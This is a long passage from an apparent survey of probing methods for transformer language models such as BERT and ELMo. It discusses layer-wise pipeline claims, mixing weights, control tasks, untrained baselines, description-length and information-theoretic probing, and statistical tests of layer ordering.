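Named entities fit the sequence less well. The paper's abstract places them between parsing and semantic roles, but the results section leaves them out of it. Many entities are easy to label at layer 1, which keeps their expected layer low, while a long tail of harder cases keeps improving in higher layers. Tenney and colleagues suggest these cases may involve finer distinctions, such as whether a name refers to an organisation or to a place with a government.

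The two summaries give different depths for the same task. For many tasks the largest gains come in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights are largest in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that let a probe guess many cases from shallow statistics, even if the difficult ones need many more layers. A part-of-speech probe gets 89% of tags right at layer 0. The largest mixing weights tend to fall on, or just after, the highest layer that still improves the score. A task can therefore have an early expected layer and a late centre of gravity if most of its examples are easy and a few are hard.

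Tenney and colleagues also measured how concentrated each set of weights or gains was, using its Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution. This is zero when all layers count equally and grows as fewer layers dominate. In the made-up example it is 0.09 bits for the mixing weights and 0.84 bits for the gains, so only the weights are close to uniform. In BERT-large, syntactic tasks tended to concentrate on a few layers, while semantic tasks were generally spread across the network. For relation classification and proto-roles, the mixing weights were nearly uniform and there were gains at almost every layer. They leave open whether BERT represents these properties poorly or whether semantic information is inherently harder to localise.

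If a task improves gradually over 24 layers, its expected layer falls near the middle even though nothing in particular need happen there, which weakens the evidence for a pipeline. *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* (Niu, Lu and Penn, 2022) raises this objection, tests the claimed order with correlations, and notes that the gain is largest at layer 1 for six of the eight tasks. It also objects to averaging layer numbers at all, because they give the order of the layers but not the distances between them. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 need not be as large as the step from layer 11 to layer 12.

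### Single sentences out of order

The pipeline order is an average over examples. Tenney and colleagues also examined individual sentences by plotting the cumulative probes' predictions at each layer of BERT-base. One sentence begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", where "smoked" means "beat easily" and "toronto" is a sports team. According to their poster, the probes settle on the semantic role of "toronto", the one that gets beaten, by layer 2 or 3, while their label for its entity type changes from a place to an organisation over layers 3 to 7. The semantic role is supposedly the higher-level decision, but it comes first here, and Tenney and colleagues infer that BERT uses it to correct the entity type.

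In "china today blacked out a cnn interview", "china today" is the name of a television network. The probes first label "today" as a common noun and a date. The part of speech changes to proper noun in layers 3 to 5, the entity type changes to organisation in layers 4 to 5, and agent becomes a candidate role in layers 6 to 9. This sentence follows the usual order, although the early labels were wrong. Coreference can also come very early. In an example from Tenney and colleagues' appendix, the probe links "him" to "the hurt man" at layer 0.

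These traces can't show how often BERT departs from the average order, because Tenney and colleagues selected ambiguous sentences, in which at least two labels had an average probability of no more than 0.7 across the layers. Each layer's label also comes from a separately trained probe, so "the model revises its decision" is an interpretation. Testing it would require changing the role information inside BERT and checking whether the entity type changes too.

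### What a mixing weight measures

A large mixing weight on layer 15 doesn't mean that the useful information was computed at layer 15. Each transformer layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so a hidden state contains the additions of all the layers below it. *M3Former* (2026), which proposes a new way of mixing layers inside a transformer, gives the relevant algebra. Call the change from one hidden state to the next an update, u(k) = h(k) − h(k−1), with u(0) = h(0). A weighted average of hidden states is then also a weighted sum of updates:

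Σ s(ℓ) · h(ℓ) = Σ b(k) · u(k), where b(k) = s(k) + s(k+1) + … + s(L)

In the made-up example, the mixing weights 0.10, 0.15, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 give the updates weights of 1.00, 0.90, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.20. Layer 3 has the largest mixing weight, but the probe's input contains more of layer 1's update than of layer 3's. This holds for any mixing weights, because b(k) can never increase with k. A probe that needs something from layer 15 has to put weight on layer 15 or above, and that weight brings in the earlier updates as well. This probably accounts for part of the gap between the early gains and the late mixing weights in BERT-large. (BERT also rescales the vector after each addition, so its updates aren't exactly what each layer added, but the algebra is the same.)

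The weights also depend on the norm (length) of the hidden states. Suppose the hidden states have norm 1 at layer 0 and norm 20 at layer 1. For both layers to contribute equally to the mixture, layer 0 needs a weight of 0.95 and layer 1 a weight of 0.05. The centre of gravity is then 0.05, although it would be 0.5 if the norms were equal.

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, found this problem in XLNet, a transformer trained to predict tokens in varying orders. They measured the norms of 500 tokens in each of three runs. XLNet's embedding layer had far smaller norms than its other layers, while BERT's norms were about the same in every layer. Toshniwal and colleagues (2020) had concluded from mixing weights that XLNet relies heavily on its embedding layer for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues reply that the large weight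 may only compensate for the small vectors. They warn that even BERT's minor differences in norm could affect the result.

Normalising the hidden states before mixing them fixes this, as Fayyaz and colleagues do in their appendix. Peters and colleagues had already noted in the ELMo paper that normalising each layer first sometimes helped, because the layers' values had different distributions. Normalising takes almost no extra work, and there is little reason to publish mixing weights without it.

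The data may barely determine the learned layer weights. When Peters and colleagues replaced a plain average of ELMo's layers with learned weights, scores on question answering, textual entailment and semantic role labelling each rose by only 0.2 points. In such a case, learning unequal weights improves a probe very little. Neighbouring layers also often have similar hidden states, so moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the probe's input.

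The centre of gravity also depends on the training settings. Peters and colleagues sometimes added a penalty of strength λ on the layer weights. At λ = 1 the mixture was effectively a plain average, while λ = 0.001 let the weights vary. With the stronger penalty, the centre of gravity will be near the middle layer for every task.

### The pull towards the middle

Equal weights on layers 0 to 24 have a centre of gravity of 12. A centre near 12 may therefore come from a sharp peak at layer 12 or from no peak at all. De Vries and colleagues make the related point that the centre matches the peak only when the weights follow a roughly normal distribution.

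The pull is stronger when the average uses scores instead of mixing weights, since even a poor layer usually scores well above zero. Fayyaz and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by its compression, a score that rises as a probe needs fewer bits to convey the labels. The table below shows the results of applying their formula to the scores they published for the 13 layers of BERT-base. The last column repeats the calculation after subtracting the layer 0 score from every layer's score.

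| Task | Best layer | Centre of gravity | Centre after subtracting layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic role | 7 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Dependency | 8 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Named entity | 9 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Coreference | 9 | 6.5 | 7.9 |
| Relation | 9 | 6.6 | 7.6 |

The best layers differ by up to two layers, but the centres of gravity are all within 0.3 of each other and close to the midpoint of 6. For dependencies, the score rises from 6.0 at layer 0 to a maximum of 15.3, so the weakest layer still gets more than a third of the strongest layer's weight. Subtracting the layer 0 score triples the spread between the tasks' centres of gravity and moves coreference clearly above dependencies. Small differences between raw centres of gravity can hide larger differences between curves, so researchers should at least report the midpoint alongside them.

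The choice of what to average can move a task from first to last in the order. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2, a 12-layer left-to-right model. Using mixing weights, they found the order part of speech, constituents, semantic roles, entities, coreference, much like the order in BERT. They then turned each probing task into a text prompt, trained a prefix that instructs the model to answer it, and removed a third of the model's 144 attention heads (the parallel attention operations within each layer), keeping those most useful for the task. The centre of gravity of the remaining heads gave the order semantic roles, coreference, constituents, entities, part of speech.

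This second order is not necessarily right. The method keeps 96 heads and each layer has only 12, so the centre must lie between 4.5 and 8.5 wherever the important heads are. Surviving heads also indicate which operations the model needs to answer, not which hidden states are useful to a probe. But the result shows that the pipeline order depends on the method, and Li and colleagues recommend using several methods before making claims about order.

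A single number can also hide variation within one task. De Vries and colleagues split their part-of-speech results by tag, using only the 1,720 test tokens that at least one of their 26 single-layer probes got wrong. Accuracy on closed classes such as determiners and pronouns generally rose for about six layers and then stayed level. Verbs kept improving for longer than nouns. Accuracy on adjectives and adverbs fell in the later layers, where the probes confused them with other tags. A summary number for part of speech averages all these curves, so it depends on the mix of words in the test set.

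### Gain over the previous layer

In a pipeline, the part-of-speech tagger is wherever the tags first get added, however long later programs carry them along. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, argue that layer curves should be read the same way, by looking for the steepest rise and not the highest point. Their simplest measure is the difference between neighbouring single-layer probes:

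gain(i) = Acc(layer i) − Acc(layer i−1)

This underestimates what a layer adds if the layer also loses something. A second version therefore gives the probe both layers joined together:

conditional gain(i) = Acc(layers i and i−1 joined) − Acc(layer i−1)

To compare tasks, they set negative conditional gains to zero and divide each remaining gain by their sum, which gives each layer's share of the total. The joined input is twice as long as the input it's compared with, so its probe has more parameters, but the two versions gave similar results.

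Kunz and Kuhlmann used BERT-base models for seven languages: Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They trained small probes on 1,000 sentences per language and averaged accuracy over ten random seeds. One pair of tasks separates words that have their most frequent part of speech from words that don't, such as "can" used as a noun. In the other pair, the probes predict the position of a word's head (its parent in the dependency tree) and of the head's head (its grandparent). Kunz and Kuhlmann expected the second task in each pair to need deeper layers.

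| Average over seven models | Best layer | Layer with largest conditional gain | Share of gains from layers 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less frequent part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Position of parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Position of grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61% |

The best layer for less frequent parts of speech is in the middle of the network, two and a half layers above the best layer for frequent ones. Their largest gain, however, comes at layer 1 in five of the seven models. In English BERT, their best layer is 7, but layer 1 accounts for 46% of the gains. Layer 1 is the first to include any context, and a neighbouring "the" is often enough to show that "can" is a noun. Kunz and Kuhlmann conclude that the features contributing most to these tasks are surprisingly shallow.

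The expected order still holds for parents and grandparents, but more weakly. The largest gains for both come at about the same layer, though a larger share of the gain for grandparents comes after the first three layers.

The best layer is more useful to someone who wants to feed one layer's hidden states to another system. The gains are more relevant to a claim about where the model computes a property. A middle-layer peak is weak evidence for such a claim on its own, because most of the rise may have happened much earlier.

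The gains ignore losses, so information that disappears at one layer and returns two layers later counts twice. They also vary widely between models. Layer 1 supplies 39% of the gains for grandparents in Swedish BERT and none in Hebrew BERT. In Hebrew BERT, the first three layers also contribute more for grandparents than for parents, contrary to the average across models. Kunz and Kuhlmann don't attribute these differences to language, because the seven models also differ in training data and procedure.

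*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports that work on assigning linguistic properties to layers has largely been abandoned because the earlier methods could not disentangle their results. Researchers still use the single-number summaries, though. For example, *Derivational Probing* reports expected layers for parts of a syntax tree with error bars over five random seeds, which the original BERT study did not include.

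## Separating what a layer encodes from what the probe learns

A probe can do well on part-of-speech tagging just by identifying each word and assigning its usual tag. Given enough parameters and labelled data, it could in principle learn any task from vectors that still identify the words.

This matters for layer curves partly because words are easier to recognise at low layers than at high ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small network to identify the word behind each hidden state from 8,282 candidates. For ELMo, its accuracy was 85.0% at layer 0, 81.5% at layer 1 and 72.9% at layer 2. For BERT-base, accuracy fell steadily from layer 0 to layer 11. Memorised pairs of words and tags are therefore more useful to a probe at low layers, and part of the decline in a part-of-speech curve may only reflect that words become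 harder to recognise.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can memorise. For part of speech, it works as follows:

1. For each word type in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are. "Dog" might become a preposition.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
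3. Train the same probe, with the same settings, on the same hidden states to predict these labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. The difference is the selectivity.

Grammar doesn't help the probe predict an arbitrary label, such as "preposition" for "dog". The probe has to recognise the word and remember its label, so its accuracy can't exceed the share of test tokens whose words occurred in training, plus some correct guesses on the rest.

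On ELMo's layer 1, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most common way to regularize probes at the time, didn't reliably raise selectivity.

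Hewitt and Liang then compared ELMo's two contextual layers:

| Task and probe | Layer 1 accuracy | Layer 2 accuracy | Layer 1 selectivity | Layer 2 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 96.6 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Part of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 97.0 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edge, bilinear | 89.7 | 84.5 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edge, one hidden layer | 92.5 | 89.5 | −1.0 | 1.4 |

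For part of speech, the linear probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2. From layer 1 to layer 2, its real accuracy drops by 0.6 points and its control accuracy by 6.0 points, from 71.2% to 65.2%. Layer 2 is more selective only because memorising is harder there. That is a good reason to doubt that the 0.6-point gap in accuracy reflects better grammatical information at layer 1, but it doesn't show that layer 2 has more of it. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer represents part of speech better.

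The dependency-edge probe finds each word's head in the sentence. The bilinear version scores a pair of words by multiplying one hidden state, a learned matrix and the other hidden state. In the control task, each word type follows one of three rules: it always attaches to itself, to the first word or to the last word. Hewitt and Liang write that layer 2 is more selective for all their probes, but in their table the bilinear probe is more selective on layer 1 (6.7) than on layer 2 (6.2). Because the probe has only three rules to memorise, compared with 45 tags for part of speech, a selectivity of 6 on this task can't be compared directly with one of 26 on part of speech.

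Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the design of control tasks. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours those that are bad at memorising. Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since learning words is a large part of learning a language. Their objection applies more strongly to using selectivity to pick a probe than to using control accuracy to diagnose a layer curve. Researchers still use selectivity in the second way. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) computes it at every layer, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) makes it the main outcome of a study of word meaning, with shuffled labels as the control.

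A control task is only useful if it offers the same shortcut as the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching, which copies a hidden state into another run of the model, will succeed. Patching works more often for states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The paper therefore assigns one random control label to each position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes outperform it.

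### Untrained encoders

A control task changes the probe's labels but not the model. The other common baseline, used in Jawahar and colleagues' study of BERT, applies the probe to a model with random weights and keeps the original labels. This untrained encoder has learned no grammar, but it still mixes information from neighbouring words into each hidden state.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, compared trained and untrained two-layer LSTMs. With about 40,000 labelled sentences for the probe, the untrained model came within 3 points of the best trained one on part of speech. They then gave the probe less data:

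| Probe training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained, layer 1 | Trained, layer 1 | Advantage of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |

The trained model is a bidirectional language model pretrained on 63 million sentences. When the probes are trained on about 400 sentences, the probe on the trained model loses only 2 points, while the probe on the untrained model does worse than giving each word its most frequent tag.

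Zhang and Bowman suspected that, with plenty of data, the probe on the untrained model memorises which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tags. To test this, they trained probes to name the words around a given token. Untrained models did better at this than every trained model. The trained models were still better at tagging, so their advantage can't come simply from preserving more of the neighbouring words.

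In their untrained model, layer 1 scored 93.7% on part of speech and layer 2 scored 90.5%. A layer curve can therefore peak at a low layer because of the architecture alone. The remedy is to probe the untrained model at every layer and compare its curve with the trained model's.

Researchers should state which weights they randomised. Zhang and Bowman randomised everything, including the word vectors. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained layer 0 and put an untrained LSTM on top, which makes a stronger baseline. With the one-hidden-layer probe, this baseline scored 97.1% on part of speech, slightly above ELMo's layer 2 at 97.0%. But the probe had much more scope to memorise on the baseline, where its selectivity was 1.6, compared with 8.8 on layer 2. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, and would make layer 2 seem to have learned nothing about part of speech.

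The check is just as easy to run on current models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) repeats a search for individually meaningful dimensions on randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B. The random versions scored 0.60 to 0.68 on average, where 0.5 is chance, while the trained versions scored 0.76 to 0.84. The paper attributes the random versions' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random mixing.

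### Description length

Zhang and Bowman varied the amount of probe data, and Hewitt and Liang varied the size of the probe. Both restrictions are arbitrary, since nobody knows in advance how tight they should be, whether that means 1% of the data or 10 hidden units. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced these restrictions with a single measure that includes the effort of learning the task.

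Alice has hidden states and their labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label probability p, she can use an efficient code to send that label in −log₂ p bits. A label with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with probability 0.99 takes 0.014 bits. Without a probe, N labels from K equally likely classes take N · log₂ K bits.

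Bob doesn't have a trained probe, and sending him its weights would also cost bits. The online code avoids this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, random seed and training procedure.
2. Alice sends the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each.
3. Both train a probe on those labels. They end up with identical probes, because they agreed on everything in advance.
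4. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block of labels.
5. Both train a new probe on all the labels sent so far, and repeat until none are left.

The description length is the total cost:

description length = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ Σⱼ log₂ pᵢ(yⱼ | hⱼ)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, and j runs over the labels in the next block, from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁. Each probe predicts only labels it hasn't trained on. If it needs a lot of data to learn the task, the early blocks are expensive, and that expense stays in the total however good the last probe is.

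A uniform code for 10,000 labels from 45 classes takes 10,000 × log₂ 45, or about 54,900 bits. The table below shows made-up code lengths for two layers.

| Labels sent | Bits per label, layer A | Total, layer A | Bits per label, layer B | Total, layer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 5.49 | 549 | 5.49 | 549 |
| 101–1,000 | 1.60 | 1,440 | 3.00 | 2,700 |
| 1,001–2,500 | 0.80 | 1,200 | 2.00 | 3,000 |
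| 2,501–5,000 | 0.50 | 1,250 | 1.00 | 2,500 |
| 5,001–10,000 | 0.21 | 1,050 | 0.21 | 1,050 |
| Description length | | about 5,490 | | about 9,800 |
| Compression | | 10 | | 5.6 |

The last probe is equally good on both layers, so an ordinary accuracy score might not distinguish the layers. The description lengths differ by almost a factor of two because the probe on layer B learned more slowly. Compression is the uniform cost divided by the description length, which for layer A is 54,900 / 5,490 = 10.

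Voita and Titov used eleven blocks, ending at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling up to 50% and 100%. The training sets for the ten probes add up to about 100% of the data, so the method takes little more compute than training one ordinary probe. They also tested a variational code, which includes the probe's weights directly in the code length and removes unneeded units during training. On ELMo's layer 1, it cut the probe's last two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for part of speech, which has real structure, but only to 272 and 260 for the control task.

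Their results for ELMo, with the online code and a probe of two hidden layers, were as follows.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, part of speech | Accuracy, control task | Description length, part of speech (kilobits) | Description length, control task (kilobits) | Compression, part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 | 29.5 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 | 53.1 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 | 44.3 |

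At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, yet the random labels take nearly twice as many bits. For part of speech, layer 1 needs fewer bits than layer 2, but layer 2 has higher selectivity. The two measures disagree because making words hard to memorise raises a layer's selectivity but doesn't improve its description length. If we subtract the description length of the real task from that of the control task, by analogy with selectivity, the difference is again larger for layer 2, at 602 kilobits compared with 419 for layer 1.

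Description length is also more stable than accuracy. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy reversed between two random seeds. Across ten probe sizes, the description length stayed between 87 and 96 kilobits for layer 1 and between 107 and 116 for layer 2.

Voita and Titov also compared ELMo with a version whose layers above layer 0 were random. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, layer 1 reached 97.8% accuracy in the trained model and 95.7% in the random one, with description lengths of 192 and 294 kilobits. Description length thus makes the trained model's advantage clear without cutting the probe's data by hand. The variational and online codes sometimes disagree, however. For coreference at layer 2, the variational code is shorter for the random model (54.3 against 56.8 kilobits), while the online code is shorter for the trained model (55 against 65). Voita and Titov write that layer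 2 is worse than layer 1 on all seven tasks, but with the online code it is slightly better on entities and relations.

Compression scores can be compared across layers on the same task and data, but not across tasks, so a compression of 53 for part of speech can't be compared with one of 4 for coreference. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer compression to description length because normalizing by the uniform code length removes the direct effect of having more labels. But compression still tends to rise with the size of the dataset, because the bits needed for learning are spread over more labels. It also depends on the number of classes and how evenly the labels are distributed among them.

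A low description length doesn't rule out memorisation either. ELMo's layer 0 compresses the part-of-speech labels by a factor of almost 30 without any context, and even the control labels compress by a factor of 7 to 17, depending on the layer. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model, combines the online code with a control task on the assumption that a selective probe will leave the control labels uncompressed. No ELMo layer would pass that test, because the probe has to memorise a word's label only once, even if the word appears a thousand times. For language, the description length at layer 0 is a more realistic reference point.

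### Can one layer contain more information than another?

Pimentel and colleagues ask what probing is supposed to estimate. Their answer is mutual information, the number of bits by which a hidden state R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the hidden state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average cross-entropy per label on unlimited test data can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A probe with lower cross-entropy gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the best probe they can find, however large, and that there is no real difference between a probe that learns the task and one that extracts structure from the vectors.

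This argument also leads to an objection to probing. A language model computes its hidden states from the sentence by a fixed function, so by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, they can't contain more information than the sentence does. The model also loses no information if two different contexts never produce exactly the same vector, which is a mild assumption for vectors of 768 real numbers. BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about a word's part of speech as the sentence does. With a perfect probe, BERT's curve would be flat from layer 1 to layer 12. Only layer 0 could be lower, since it has no context.

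They also measured how much information context adds to the word alone. In eleven languages, they compared the information in multilingual BERT's vectors with that in fastText's static word vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. In English, part-of-speech tags start with 3.61 bits of uncertainty. BERT reduces this to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so BERT's advantage is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than fastText on part-of-speech tags in only five of the eleven languages, but it did better on dependency labels in all eleven, with the largest gain, 12.2%, in English.

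In Turkish, the estimated gain for part of speech was −0.13 bits, although in theory a contextual vector can never contain less information than the word alone. The estimate was negative because the probes were imperfect, even with 50 attempts. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) points out that the error in such an estimate is small when the two probes fit about equally well. A researcher can't check that condition from the two scores alone.

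The usual reply is that probes measure how easy the information is to extract. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version because mutual information ignores how hard the document is to decode. Likewise, a function that assigns every sentence a unique whole number preserves all the sentence's information but is useless in practice. Pimentel and colleagues accept much of this and recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction, though they note that it is hard to define.

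Hewitt and colleagues define usable information as the reduction in uncertainty that the best probe in a chosen family, such as all linear probes, can achieve. If the family includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited family, processing can increase usable information, so the curve across layers can rise. I find no conflict between this and the theorem, since they concern different quantities. It is accurate to report that a linear probe can predict dependency labels better from layer 8 than from layer 4, but not that layer 8 contains more syntax.

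The choice of probe family still matters, because a linear probe can underestimate a layer whose classes need curved boundaries. *DIRECTPROBE* (Zhou and Srikumar, 2021) clusters hidden states without training a classifier. It merges nearby states that share a label, as long as clusters with different labels don't overlap. If it ends with one cluster per label, a linear classifier can fit the training data. For 17 part-of-speech tags, BERT-base gave 17 clusters and RoBERTa-large gave 1,487, so a linear probe would suit BERT-base better.

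Hewitt and colleagues also address the problem of word identity directly. Their conditional probe always receives the layer 0 vector, alongside the hidden state from layer ℓ:

conditional score(ℓ) = Score(layer 0 and layer ℓ joined) − Score(layer 0 joined with zeros)

A higher layer's score then doesn't drop just because the word is harder to recognise there, since the probe's input already includes the word. The zeros keep the two inputs the same length. The method resembles the conditional gain from the previous section, but uses layer 0 instead of the layer immediately below.

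The table below lists the part-of-speech results for ELMo. The last two rows use a different corpus and a coarser set of 17 tags.

| Measure | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Better layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, linear probe | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1 |
| Selectivity, linear probe | 26.0 | 31.4 | 2 |
| Description length (kilobits, lower is better) | 96 | 115 | 1 |
| Usable information minus that of layer 0 (bits) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 |
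| Usable information when the probe also has layer 0 (bits) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1 |

Layer 1 stays ahead when the probe also receives the word, but its lead shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.02. Word identity therefore explains part of the gap, as Hewitt and Liang said. In RoBERTa-base, conditional probing keeps the part-of-speech curve high into much deeper layers, so most of the usual decline comes from information that was already in layer 0. Conditional probing also narrows the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it leaves the curves for named entities and sentiment unchanged.

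### Probes that read the neighbouring words

Giving the probe layer 0 as well accounts for the word itself, but the probe may also recognise the words next to it. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to identify the words up to three places away from a token, using only that token's hidden state. In BERT-base, accuracy for the next word rose from about 12% at layer 0 to 62.3% at layer 3. Accuracy peaked at 51.2% for the previous word (layer 2) and at 24.2% for words two places away (layer 6).

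A probe may be able to predict a word's tag from clues such as "the" before "can", even if the model has never computed anything like a part of speech. Kunz and Kuhlmann's context-only hypothesis is that the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that anyone who claims to have found linguistic structure should be able to reject this hypothesis, and that the standard baselines aren't enough to do so. A control task doesn't test whether the probe uses context, because its labels depend only on the word itself, and layer 0 has no context for the probe to use. An untrained encoder does preserve context, but a trained one may preserve it in a form that is easier to read, so a higher score for the trained model doesn't rule out the hypothesis.

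The same experiment suggests another explanation for the pipeline order of tasks in BERT. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to read from layers 2 and 3, and more distant words from a few layers higher. Part of speech depends mostly on the immediate neighbours, while parsing and semantic tasks need words from further away. The tasks could therefore peak in the observed order without BERT performing any of the steps of a pipeline. Kunz and Kuhlmann present this as an alternative interpretation, but their experiments don't test it against the original one.

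They also found that, on dependency labels, probes trained on up to 1,024 examples did better with layer 0 of BERT than with layer 6, probably because frequent words such as "the" are easiest to learn from layer 0. So a very small training set doesn't automatically favour the layer with more structure. This is compatible with Zhang and Bowman's result, since they were comparing trained with untrained models, and 1% of their data still contained several thousand labelled words.

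Vector size matters in the same way. ELMo's layer 0 has half as many numbers as layer 1. When Kunz and Kuhlmann doubled layer 0 by joining each vector to a copy of itself, which adds no information, layer 0 overtook layer 1 for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. Final accuracy hardly changed. The online code includes the probe's losses from those early stages, so comparisons of description length should use vectors of the same size at every layer.

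One way to test the context-only hypothesis is to give a baseline probe the layer 0 vectors of the word and its neighbours. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, develops this kind of comparison into a general method. The researcher first declares which simple inputs count as trivial. The best prediction from those inputs is the floor, the best prediction from the full input is the ceiling, and the result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

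recovered share = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested this on small transformers trained to combine the results of simulated studies. On a new distribution of data, the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the new data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell too, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the recovered share was almost the same, at 78% before and 82% after, so the lower score doesn't indicate a worse representation. Garg also re-examined four well-known probing studies of language models and found that the input text alone largely explains some of their results.

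Within a single layer-by-layer curve, the floor and ceiling are the same at every layer, so this calculation rescales the curve without changing its shape. It is more useful for comparing datasets or tasks. The ceiling is hard to estimate for real text, and an estimate that is too low makes the recovered share too high.

### Choosing a check

The right check depends on which simpler explanation would undermine the claim:

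| Claim | Simpler explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The score reflects more than memorised words | The probe learned a label for each word | Control task at every layer |
| The contextual layers add something | The word alone predicts the label | Conditional probe with layer 0 |
| Pretraining produced the property | The architecture passes on enough of the input | Untrained encoder at every layer, with small and large probe training sets |
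| The property is easier to extract at one layer than another | Final accuracies are too close to separate | Description length |
| The hidden states contain syntax | The probe recognises nearby words | Probe on the layer 0 vectors of the word and its neighbours |

For an ordinary layer curve, a sensible default is a linear probe that receives layer 0 as well as the layer being tested, scored by online description length. Hewitt and colleagues note that conditioning on layer 0 can be combined with description length. A comparison with an untrained encoder is worth adding whenever the claim is about learning, which includes every curve over checkpoints. None of these checks can show whether the model uses the property. If the checks rank two layers differently, as they do for ELMo, the researcher should report both rankings and explain what each one measures.

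## Testing whether differences between layers are real

Every layer curve has a highest point, even if the layers are equally good. On Jawahar and colleagues' nearly flat curve for verb tense in BERT-base, layer 9 scores highest at 90.0%, but layers 6 to 11 are all within 0.3 points of each other.

The ten tasks come from *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) and have 10,000 test sentences each. At 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is therefore about plus or minus 0.6 points, twice the largest gap. The labels aren't accurate enough for such fine distinctions either. They come from an automatic parser, and when one of the researchers checked 200 of the tense labels, only 85% were right. A probe that scores 90% is probably reproducing some of the parser's mistakes.

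### Do the best layers follow the claimed order?

Niu and colleagues tested whether the best layers for the ten tasks follow the order surface, syntactic, semantic. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the tasks in pairs. A pair is concordant if the task from the later group has the higher best layer, and discordant if it has the lower one. With C concordant and D discordant pairs out of N,

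τ = (C − D) / √[(N − pairs tied on group) · (N − pairs tied on layer)]

A τ of 0 means no relationship, and 1 is the maximum. Ten tasks make 45 pairs. Of these, 14 are in the same group and 5 have the same best layer, so τ = (24 − 3) / √(31 × 40) = 0.596.

| Layers assigned to tasks | Tasks | Concordant pairs | Discordant pairs | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each task | all ten | 24 | 3 | 0.596 |
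| Best layer for each task | without surface tasks | 8 | 3 | 0.269 |
| A different layer for each task | all ten | 24 | 7 | 0.455 |
| A different layer for each task | without surface tasks | 8 | 7 | 0.049 |

In the last two rows, each task must use a different layer, and the layers are chosen to maximize the product of the ten accuracies.

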